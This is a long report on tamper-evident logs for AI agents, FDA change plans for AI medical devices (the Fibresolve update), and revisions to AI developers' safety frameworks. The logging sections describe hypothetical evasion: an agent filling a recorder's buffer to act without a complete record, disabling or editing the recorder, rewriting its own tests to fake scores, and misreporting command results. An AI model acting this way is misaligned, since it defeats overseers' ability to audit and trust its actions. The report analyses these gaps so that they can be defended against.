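NovaFabric saves a whole agent run as a signed package with an outside timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), *NovaFabric*, the software rejected packages altered in any of three ways and captured every expected call to a model or tool server. However, it captured on average only 65 percent of everything it should have recorded in each scenario, because it does not yet capture some kinds of event.

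NovaFabric can also replay a run with the model's saved answers. No replay contacted a live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools finished, because the software does not substitute saved tool responses. The design is supposed to let outsiders verify a package with standard tools, but no independent verifier has tried. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

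*Right to History*, by Jing Zhang, describes PunkGo, a log for personal computers that runs as a separate program to which agents submit their actions. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of up to 1.3 milliseconds. In one test, an agent submitted 15 actions that it had permission to perform and five that it did not. PunkGo recorded the permitted actions and rejected the others without logging them. An agent that repeatedly tried to change a forbidden file would therefore leave no record of its attempts, unless someone added the optional logging of rejections that Zhang proposes.

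Agents that use PunkGo also run commands themselves and report the results. PunkGo checks the format of each report but not whether it is accurate. After a faulty rewrite, an agent might report the wrong output for every command, and PunkGo would store those reports in a log that passes every integrity check.

### Waiting until the record is safe

A log can also lose entries without any tampering. Suppose a program approves an agent's request to delete a file and writes the log entry a moment later. If the computer crashes in between, the agent may already have deleted the file, but no record of the approval exists. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this gap. Either the program waits until the entry is stored before it answers, or a crash may erase the record.

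Agents that edit themselves are especially at risk of losing log entries, because a bad edit can crash the program. If the recorder runs inside the same program and doesn't save each entry immediately, the crash can erase the record of the edit that caused it.

Beshane built a prototype that checks requests against a simple rule and returns a signed receipt for each decision. Each receipt shows whether the record was already in durable storage. The table gives results from tests on one Apple computer with four workers sending requests at once.

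| When the program answers | Median time | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Without keeping a record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| After a write that a crash can still erase | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After the system reports that the record is in durable storage | 16 ms | about 240 |

Waiting for durable storage brought each decision to 16 milliseconds, about 113 times slower than the ordinary write. Much of that time was spent in a queue, because the prototype stores one record at a time to keep them in order. With a single worker, the median was about 4 milliseconds. A service that screens thousands of requests a second would have to store records in groups, but an agent that acts once a second would barely slow down. Agents create new versions even less often. Waiting 16 milliseconds for each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would have added 1.3 seconds to a run of about two weeks.

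NovaFabric, by contrast, drops or summarises events when its local buffer is full, so the agent never has to wait. This suits a company that mainly wants to monitor its agents, but an agent could fill the buffer with events and then act without leaving a complete record.

After a crash, Beshane's prototype removes an unfinished final record but will not start if a complete record is damaged or a sequence number is missing. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second. The prototype cannot detect if someone replaces the whole log with an older valid copy, but a client who had kept a signed receipt for a record missing from that copy could still prove that the record existed.

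### Where the log has to sit and who should hold it

If an agent can edit the recorder, a hash chain offers little protection. The agent's next version could stop recording, and the existing chain would still be valid because no old entry had changed. The recorder therefore has to run where the agent has no permission to change files or stop programs. PunkGo runs its recorder as a separate program, which meets this condition only while the agent lacks administrator rights on the computer.

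The recorder also has to control the action. An agent that holds the database password can delete data without going through the recorder. If only the recorder has the password, the agent has to submit its command, and the recorder can store the command before passing it on. This also avoids PunkGo's reliance on the agent's own reports, at least for actions that go through the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, but have not built, a recorder that runs on hardware supporting remote attestation, so that outsiders can check that it is the published program.

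When an agent replaces itself, software outside the agent should finish writing the new code, its hash, the name of the model and the parent version's hash to durable storage before starting the new version. That software should also run the tests, because an agent that can edit its tests can produce any score. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial example, because its agents cannot change how its fixed outer program maintains the archive.

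As with any hash chain, someone other than the operator also needs a copy of the recent hashes. The choice of who keeps it depends on who might dispute the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for a company's internal investigations. If a company and a customer already trust the same auditor or timestamping service, they can use that. A public blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust.

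Hashes cannot restore a lost record, so someone outside the agent's reach also has to keep the log entries and the code of every version. This includes versions that the Darwin Gödel Machine would discard, because a version that failed its tests may still have acted while it was running.

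## Medical devices whose changes are approved before they are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent after another agent has written it. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can instead describe a change and agree with the regulator on how to test it before making the change.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device in one particular version. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version FDA reviewed. According to Healthcare Dive, the AI devices on the market when FDA completed its guidance in 2024 were "locked", meaning they could not adapt during use. A manufacturer can update a locked device, but it normally needs a new submission to FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model that improves with each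 batch of data could therefore need repeated reviews.

In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed agreeing on changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer does not need a new submission for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that FDA authorised along with the device.

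FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA's summary of the current edition (2025) describes the same three parts. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the 2025 edition also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a submission. Both editions are recommendations, but the statute and regulations behind them are binding.

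### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the planned changes. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining the model on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a subgroup of the patients the device is already meant for. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such changes can go.

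The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change:

1. It collects new data and keeps the test data separate from the data used for training.
2. It retrains the model, changing only the components that the plan identifies.
3. It tests the new version against criteria set in advance, and compares it with both the original device and the last modified version.
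4. If the new version passes, the manufacturer installs it, updates the labelling, tells users what they need to know and monitors the device in use.

If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a corrupted file spoiled the results, but the manufacturer itself decides whether the cause was unrelated.

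The double comparison in step 3 guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. Their rule was stricter because it also compared each new version with every approved version in between.

The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

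### Changes outside the plan

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. A manufacturer could plan to retrain software that looks for one lung disease, but not to turn it into a test for another. FDA believes most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for) would also be hard to judge in advance.

A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan, or tests a planned change differently from how the plan specifies, will probably need a new submission. If it skips the submission, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. Changes too minor to need a submission do not belong in a plan, and the manufacturer documents them in its own records.

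If FDA and the manufacturer cannot resolve problems with the plan during the review, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan, and FDA can still authorise the device without it.

### Version records, labels and notices

The plan needs a version history too. FDA asks the manufacturer to give the plan a title and version number, and expects to cite both in the authorisation letter. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, in which FDA recommends including a summary of the changes and, where feasible, a redline (a copy with every change marked).

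For each update, the manufacturer must produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to FDA and keep it in its own files. Under the quality rules cited in the 2024 guidance, it must keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after the device is released for sale. If the device's label must carry a unique device identifier, a new version needs a new identifier. The identifier distinguishes versions but, unlike a hash, cannot be used to confirm that the software is unaltered.

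Manufacturers should tell users in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change how it performs. FDA recommends that after an update they add a description of the change, the device's current performance, the data behind the change and how users will learn about it, for example through a version history. They should leave out planned changes they have not yet made, because describing these could mislead users.

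In its next submission, the manufacturer should summarise the changes it has made under the plan. FDA does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate, but it limits their use in authorising other devices. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new device must be compared with the older device as FDA authorised it, before any changes under a plan, unless FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission.

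### The second version of Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive", and a team of specialists makes the diagnosis.

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* explains why the agency authorised version 1 despite serious doubts. In a test on 300 patients, the device flagged 41 percent of those with IPF (its sensitivity) and left 87 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity). The company compared sensitivity with that of a panel of experts, who were told to be strict about diagnosing IPF, and specificity with a fixed value of 80 percent. FDA objected that both benchmarks favoured the device. It was also unsure whether results from scans made between 2005 and 2018 would hold for modern equipment. It saw "a small probable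 benefit" and required the company to study the device on modern scans after release.

FDA (2025) cleared a change plan for Fibresolve on 7 November 2025, about four months after receiving the application. The public summary permits three kinds of change:

- a new model architecture
- new training data
- extra inputs besides the scan, with age, sex and lung function tests given as possible examples

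For all three, the summary requires the new version to be equivalent to the previous one by the statistical standards of the original clearance. It does not specify whether those standards include the choice of comparisons that FDA had criticised.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, July 2026) reported the results for version 2. The company had added a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can breathe out). The two models produce a joint answer. If any of the extra inputs is missing, the software uses version 1 alone, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test. Both versions analysed the same patients as in the original study.

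| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without IPF left unflagged | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol required the company to show that any loss was smaller than ten percentage points. Version 2 passed easily on both measures. That margin is generous, since a version whose sensitivity fell from 41 to 31 percent would miss about a quarter of the patients version 1 finds.

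The versions disagreed on ten patients. The published percentages imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them and version 1 for two, so the update probably made little difference. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was modest and not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that version 2 performs about as well as version 1 on these patients, but it does not resolve FDA's earlier doubts, because it comes from the same scans as before. The reported formal comparison also used all 300 scans, although FDA authorised Fibresolve only for scans with slices up to 3 mm thick, and only 137 met this condition. Version 2 was right about three more of those 137 patients overall than version 1.

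The update also combined two of the permitted changes, a new architecture and new inputs. FDA recommends planning to test each change both separately and together, where applicable. The researchers report only the combined result, so readers cannot tell which change helped or whether one offset harm from the other.

The public documents are also inconsistent about when FDA authorised the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, three of whom work for IMVARIA, write that the plan was part of the original authorisation. FDA does not mention a plan in its summary of that decision, and in its 2025 summary it describes the plan as an addition to the original device. The date matters because a test margin is most convincing if the company chose it before seeing the results. The researchers say the protocol specified the margin in advance, but do not give the date of the test.

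FDA can settle this by checking its copy of the protocol, but outsiders can't. If FDA had published a hash of the protocol with its letter, IMVARIA could now release the text and anyone could confirm that it matched the protocol FDA cleared in November 2025.

### What an outsider can read

| Evidence about Fibresolve | Where outsiders can find it |
|---|---|
| Existence of the plan | FDA's public database and clearance letter |
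| Permitted changes and type of test | FDA's public summary |
| Plan's title and version number | Not in the clearance letter, although FDA's guidance says it will cite them |
| Full protocol | Not in FDA's public documents |
| Ten-point margin | The company's journal article |
| Overall results for version 2 | The company's journal article |
| Results behind the article's analysis | From the researchers, on reasonable request |

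FDA recommends that public summaries include the performance requirements for planned changes. The summary for Fibresolve states the requirement only as "non-inferior absolute performance" and gives no number. Without the journal article, an outsider would know that IMVARIA could add lung function to the model but not how much worse the new version was allowed to be.

It should be possible to count the devices with plans, because the entry for Fibresolve in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database has a field that records whether FDA authorised a plan. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the total number of AI devices at over 1,247 by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, but this includes devices without plans. A count would not show how much manufacturers disclose. That would require comparing the summaries, because Fibresolve alone cannot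 show what is typical.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. A provider must have such a system assessed against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, described it in the technical documentation and included it in the initial assessment.

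The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, so that national authorities can inspect it. FDA's rules set a shorter fixed minimum of two years, although the requirement can last longer for a device with a long expected life. Neither requirement makes the documents public.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically while they operate. A change plan does not show which version analysed a particular patient's scan. The log could help to show this, but only if the provider records the version with each result.

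There is little practical experience with these duties yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The original Act puts medical devices in the second group.

### Safety and access to the evidence

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, claims that change plans make regulation more efficient "without compromising patient safety oversight". There are good reasons to think these plans can protect patients. FDA examines the proposed changes and tests before authorising the plan, and a manufacturer cannot lower its standards after a disappointing result without breaking the plan. Patients may also get improvements sooner.

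FDA approves the method in a predetermined change control plan before there are any results. Ordinarily, it would review the evidence for a significant new version and publish a decision. Under a plan, the manufacturer judges whether its own version passed and keeps the evidence on file. FDA can inspect those files, but it has no scheduled review of each update, and a later submission needs only a summary. Oversight therefore depends more on the quality of the original test and on whether FDA inspects the records.

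For Fibresolve, the lost review probably mattered little, because the two versions gave the same answer for 290 of 300 patients. The risk is greater when a device changes more, or when the manufacturer repeats a weak test at every update. Outside researchers could find such weaknesses if manufacturers published the numerical criteria when FDA authorised the plan and the results when they released each version. FDA lets companies withhold trade secrets, but IMVARIA published its margin and its results while keeping the details of its model private.

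## The version record of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

IMVARIA cannot loosen the test in its change plan without going back to FDA. By contrast, an AI developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model usually writes, interprets and revises that promise itself. Anthropic published such a promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026. As with any guarantee about conduct, readers have to use the dated texts to see what the company promised, what it later stopped promising, and how clearly it announced the change.

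### What the first version promised

The policy deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The 2023 version used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more dangerous models needed the safeguards of higher levels. If its safety procedures fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

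Anthropic also promised to define the tests for the next level before it trained models at the current one. Without this promise, a company with ASL-3 models could train a model that belonged in ASL-4 and not notice. It could also define ASL-4 afterwards, when it knew how its newest model performed and had a commercial reason to set the threshold just above that model's performance.

### Where Anthropic records changes

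Anthropic (2026) keeps a web page that links to the policy's current and earlier versions and gives a dated summary of each change. For some versions, the page also links to a redline. The policy document has its own changelog at the back. The table shows what the page offered at the start of July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main change | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
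| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards | No |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New capability thresholds | No |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer insider threats covered | Yes |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | No |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | Yes |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the company's trust over outside reviews | Yes |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Yes |

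Version 3.4 followed on 8 July 2026. It was apparently still current on 12 November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the page's latest dated entry was for a risk report from August.

The old versions are online, so readers can make their own redlines by running two of them through a comparison program. This works well for version 2.1 but would not help much with 3.0, where nearly every line is new. The page lists no hashes, so to check that the 2023 file is still the original, a reader needs a copy that someone else saved at the time.

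The page also contains some evidence of whether Anthropic kept its promises. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. Version 2.0, published the same day, extended the interval to six months, so readers can see both the missed deadline and the looser rule that replaced it.

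### The promise to define the next level's tests

Anthropic dropped the promise about the next level's tests in version 2.1. According to the 2.1 entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into separate levels. Instead, it would reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

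The summary on the web page describes version 2.1 as "minor updates". It mentions the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds in almost the same words as the changelog, but leaves out the changelog's next sentence, which describes the earlier commitment that this one replaced. Someone who read only the web page would think that Anthropic had simply added a commitment.

The old promise required the ASL-4 tests to exist by the time Anthropic began training an ASL-3 model, and an outsider could ask on that day whether they did. The new promise requires the company to reconsider its list but allows it to leave the list unchanged. Anthropic's reason for the change is plausible, since a model may be dangerous in biology and harmless in other areas. But the company could have kept a similar promise for each threshold.

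In May 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of quietly retreating from its safety commitments, citing this one as his main example. Mikhail Samin, another critic of the company, also objected to how it had dropped the promise. After a further response from Anthropic, Lovely amended his article to say that a redline linked from the web page did discuss the change.

That redline was probably the one for version 2.2, because the page lists none for 2.1. If it compares 2.1 with 2.2, as one would expect, it would not show the promise as a deletion, because neither version contained it. A reader would have found the explanation only in the changelog at the back of the document. Both sides therefore had a point, because Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a place where few readers of a "minor" update would look.

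Critics of the policy tend to combine two complaints, that Anthropic changed a promise and that it made the change hard to see. The complaint about changing the promise concerns the company's conduct, and judging it depends on Anthropic's reasons and on who had relied on the promise. The other complaint is about the record, and Anthropic could have avoided it here by adding one sentence to a web page.

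### Insiders and version 2.2

With version 2.2, Anthropic reduced its guarantee again but disclosed the change much more clearly. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. It had covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 no longer covered any sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic explained the change in the changelog, summarised it on the web page and published a redline.

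Anthropic argued that the standard did not need to cover these people. In its view, the danger with biological weapons came from many users getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on any topic) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For models that automate AI research, the company was more worried about the AI sabotaging its work. The argument about the number of employees is the weakest of these, because one successful theft is enough and nobody can recall stolen weights.

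Critics objected more to the timing of the change than to the reasoning behind it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and eight days later Anthropic announced that it was applying the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anyone who read version 2.1 in April would have expected the first ASL-3 model to be protected against more kinds of insider than it was. The redline shows what changed, but not whether Anthropic narrowed the standard because it could not meet the old one in time.

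The third edition of the policy again covers malicious insiders. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, once their models can automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

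### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, the company separated what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. As worded in version 3.4, the appendix requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations:

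- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their level of protection, and delay until it does.

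Suppose instead that one careless competitor is only a month behind. Neither situation applies, so the policy no longer requires Anthropic to wait. The 2023 version would have required it to pause if its own safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic mainly argues that the world may become less safe if a responsible developer pauses alone. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company had hoped its policy would lead to industry standards or laws, and that this had happened only in part. Anthropic also found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future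 models and now prefers a convincing argument that a model is safe.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, considers the original strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments.

The argument about competitors has some force, but Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023. It later learned that rivals and governments had not followed as far as it hoped. The company also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which its own pause would make the world less safe, had "not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. That was more honest than breaking the promise when the choice came, but nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have kept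 it.

### A promise that its maker can revise

Thezvi objects mainly that others had relied on the promise when making important decisions. He thinks Anthropic broke it, gave too little thought to the harm this would do, and made it harder for AI developers and governments to trust each other's commitments. He also thanks the company for announcing the change openly and in advance.

Anthropic has changed how it describes the policy, though it can reply that it never hid its right to revise it. The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) says that managing AI risks should be "iterative", but it also calls the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also uses the phrase "a public commitment". By version 3.4, the company was calling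 the policy a "voluntary framework" and writing that it had always intended it to be "a living document".

The earlier policy was a commitment that Anthropic could change, so both descriptions of it were accurate. Readers who noticed only the commitment expected more than the text guaranteed, and Anthropic benefited from that expectation when it presented itself as the careful developer. The critics are therefore right that the company owed people a good explanation, even though it had followed its own rules for revising the policy.

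In a second post under the same title, thezvi concludes that version 3.0 is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that the policy depends on trust in Anthropic because the company can change the text whenever it likes.

The complaint about visibility is much weaker for version 3.0 than for 2.1. Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a separate post the same day, newspapers reported it widely, and the new policy's introduction describes the break with the old approach. The changelog is less helpful, because its two-sentence entry for 3.0 only calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to the post. If that link stops working, readers won't learn from the entry that the pause commitment was removed.

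In version 3.1, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, after readers found the earlier wording unclear. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment standards. Chief executive Dario Amodei called this a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The delay is good evidence that dropping the promise did not end all restraint. But Anthropic chose the delay and its length, and outsiders cannot hold it to a similar one next time.

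### One threshold, reworded twice

Several of the policy's strictest measures depend on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. In version 3.0, Anthropic described this as fitting two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, so in version 3.1 the company specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress itself. It revised the definition again in 3.4. The condition on speed is now roughly

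r ≥ 2 × max(r_e, r_f)

Here r is the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, r_e is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and r_f is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

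If progress without AI would have slowed to half its former best rate, and AI tools bring it back to that rate, then r_f = 1, r_e = 0.5 and r = 1. AI has made progress twice as fast as it would have been, but r is still below 2 × r_f, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic explains in the changelog that it added this rule because a steady pace need not lead to runaway acceleration.

The company is inconsistent about how much these revisions matter. On the web page, it writes that the changes in 3.1 do not significantly affect the policy's substance. In the changelog, it writes that they are mostly clarifications but that the new definition involves "some substantive changes".

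The exact wording soon became important. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold first among the changes to the policy since the previous report. The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed part of this report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Zinner reports that, according to METR, the private figures implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed. Because 1.97 is so close to 2, a small change in the definition can change whether the threshold counts as crossed.

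On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no announcement on the policy page, so someone relying on that page would know how the threshold was defined but not that Anthropic considered it met. The prospectus has a better record in one respect, because the US securities regulator holds each version. Zinner could compare the texts of 26 October, 2 November and 10 November and see that the last one drops a sentence saying no current model exceeded the threshold.

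It is also unclear what the declaration requires Anthropic to do. Anthropic must get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. But the company based its declaration on expected progress, and a day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering another revision to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models.

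### What version 3.4 promises about later changes

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog. Outsiders may have no time to object if a version takes effect the day it is published.

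Anthropic also promises to keep the current version of the policy on its website. Earlier versions are there now too, but the policy does not require Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic does promise to keep past versions available for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original text of a goal to find weaknesses in its safeguards, set on 19 February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The company reports that it met the goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Because the original text is still available, readers can compare it with the reported result.

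An outside reviewer is supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could compare each pair of versions with the changelog, but the policy does not specifically require this.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic handles its legal duties, including those under California's law on advanced AI, in a separate document called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls it a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends both the framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility.

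The framework also has a changelog, but Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions it describes. Unless someone outside the company saved them, readers have only Anthropic's description of what changed. By contrast, a reader who doubts the Responsible Scaling Policy's summary of version 2.1 can open versions 2.0 and 2.1 and find the missing promise.

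## How much change AI developers' changelogs leave out

The promise that disappeared from version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy is one example of a change that a summary left out. To find out how common such omissions are, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared every promise in each old policy with the new text, and then with what the developer told readers about the revision. The study covers most of the revisions that AI developers have made to their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which a developer explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. A silent change is a material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

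### A collection of old frameworks

Twenty companies have promised to publish a safety framework, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Zhu tried to collect every public version of those twelve frameworks. The list has 52 entries, 43 for framework files and nine for related documents, with a SHA-256 hash for each file. Fourteen files came from the Internet Archive instead of the developers. Three entries have no file, all of them early versions of the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic has withdrawn.

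The paper prints only the first eight characters of each hash, which a forger could match by trying about four billion variants of a file. Readers who want to be sure that a file is unaltered can check it against the full hash in the published list.

Seven of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks, 19 times in total. Anthropic published a redline for five of its eight revisions. Developers listed individual changes for six other revisions and described the changes in prose for four more. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

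### How to count a silent change

Zhu wrote a set of coding rules with four steps for each pair of versions:

1. List every commitment in the earlier version, at any strength from "must" to "may".
2. Find its counterpart in the later version and code it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated to another document. Commitments with no earlier counterpart count as added.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result.
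4. Read only the developer's own account of the revision, and ask whether a reader would learn that this commitment changed in this direction.

Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore a material weakening, and so is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Dropping an item that follows "for example" is not material, because the rule it illustrated still applies.

In the last step, a change is announced if the reader would learn of it and partly announced if the developer names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is silent. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

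strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025, with a changelog of twelve numbered items. Zhu found 42 material changes between the two versions, of which OpenAI had announced 18, partly announced 14 and not identified 10. The strict omission rate, which counts partly announced changes as omitted, is 24/42, or 57 percent (95 percent interval 42 to 71 percent). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes OpenAI did not identify, is 10/42, or 24 percent (13 to 39 percent). The intervals are wide because the number of changes is small.

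OpenAI disclosed some unwelcome changes. In item 11, it announced that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. But it did not mention weakening a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. In the second version, outside evaluation is at OpenAI's discretion.

The changelog also omits a footnote under which models distilled, fine-tuned or quantised from a model below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. (Distilling means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.) This rule is reasonable for most compressed copies, which rarely gain dangerous abilities that the original lacked. It is less reassuring for fine-tuning, which can teach a model new skills and weaken its refusals. Zhu codes the footnote as a silent weakening.

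### What the twelve revisions show

Zhu applied these rules to 12 of the 19 revisions, which produced 710 coded commitments. The other seven are Anthropic's five redlined revisions, its version 2.1, and one more revision. Because version 2.1 was left out, the figures don't include the dropped promise about tests for the next safety level.

| Revision | Developer's account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
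|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first to second | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to second | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
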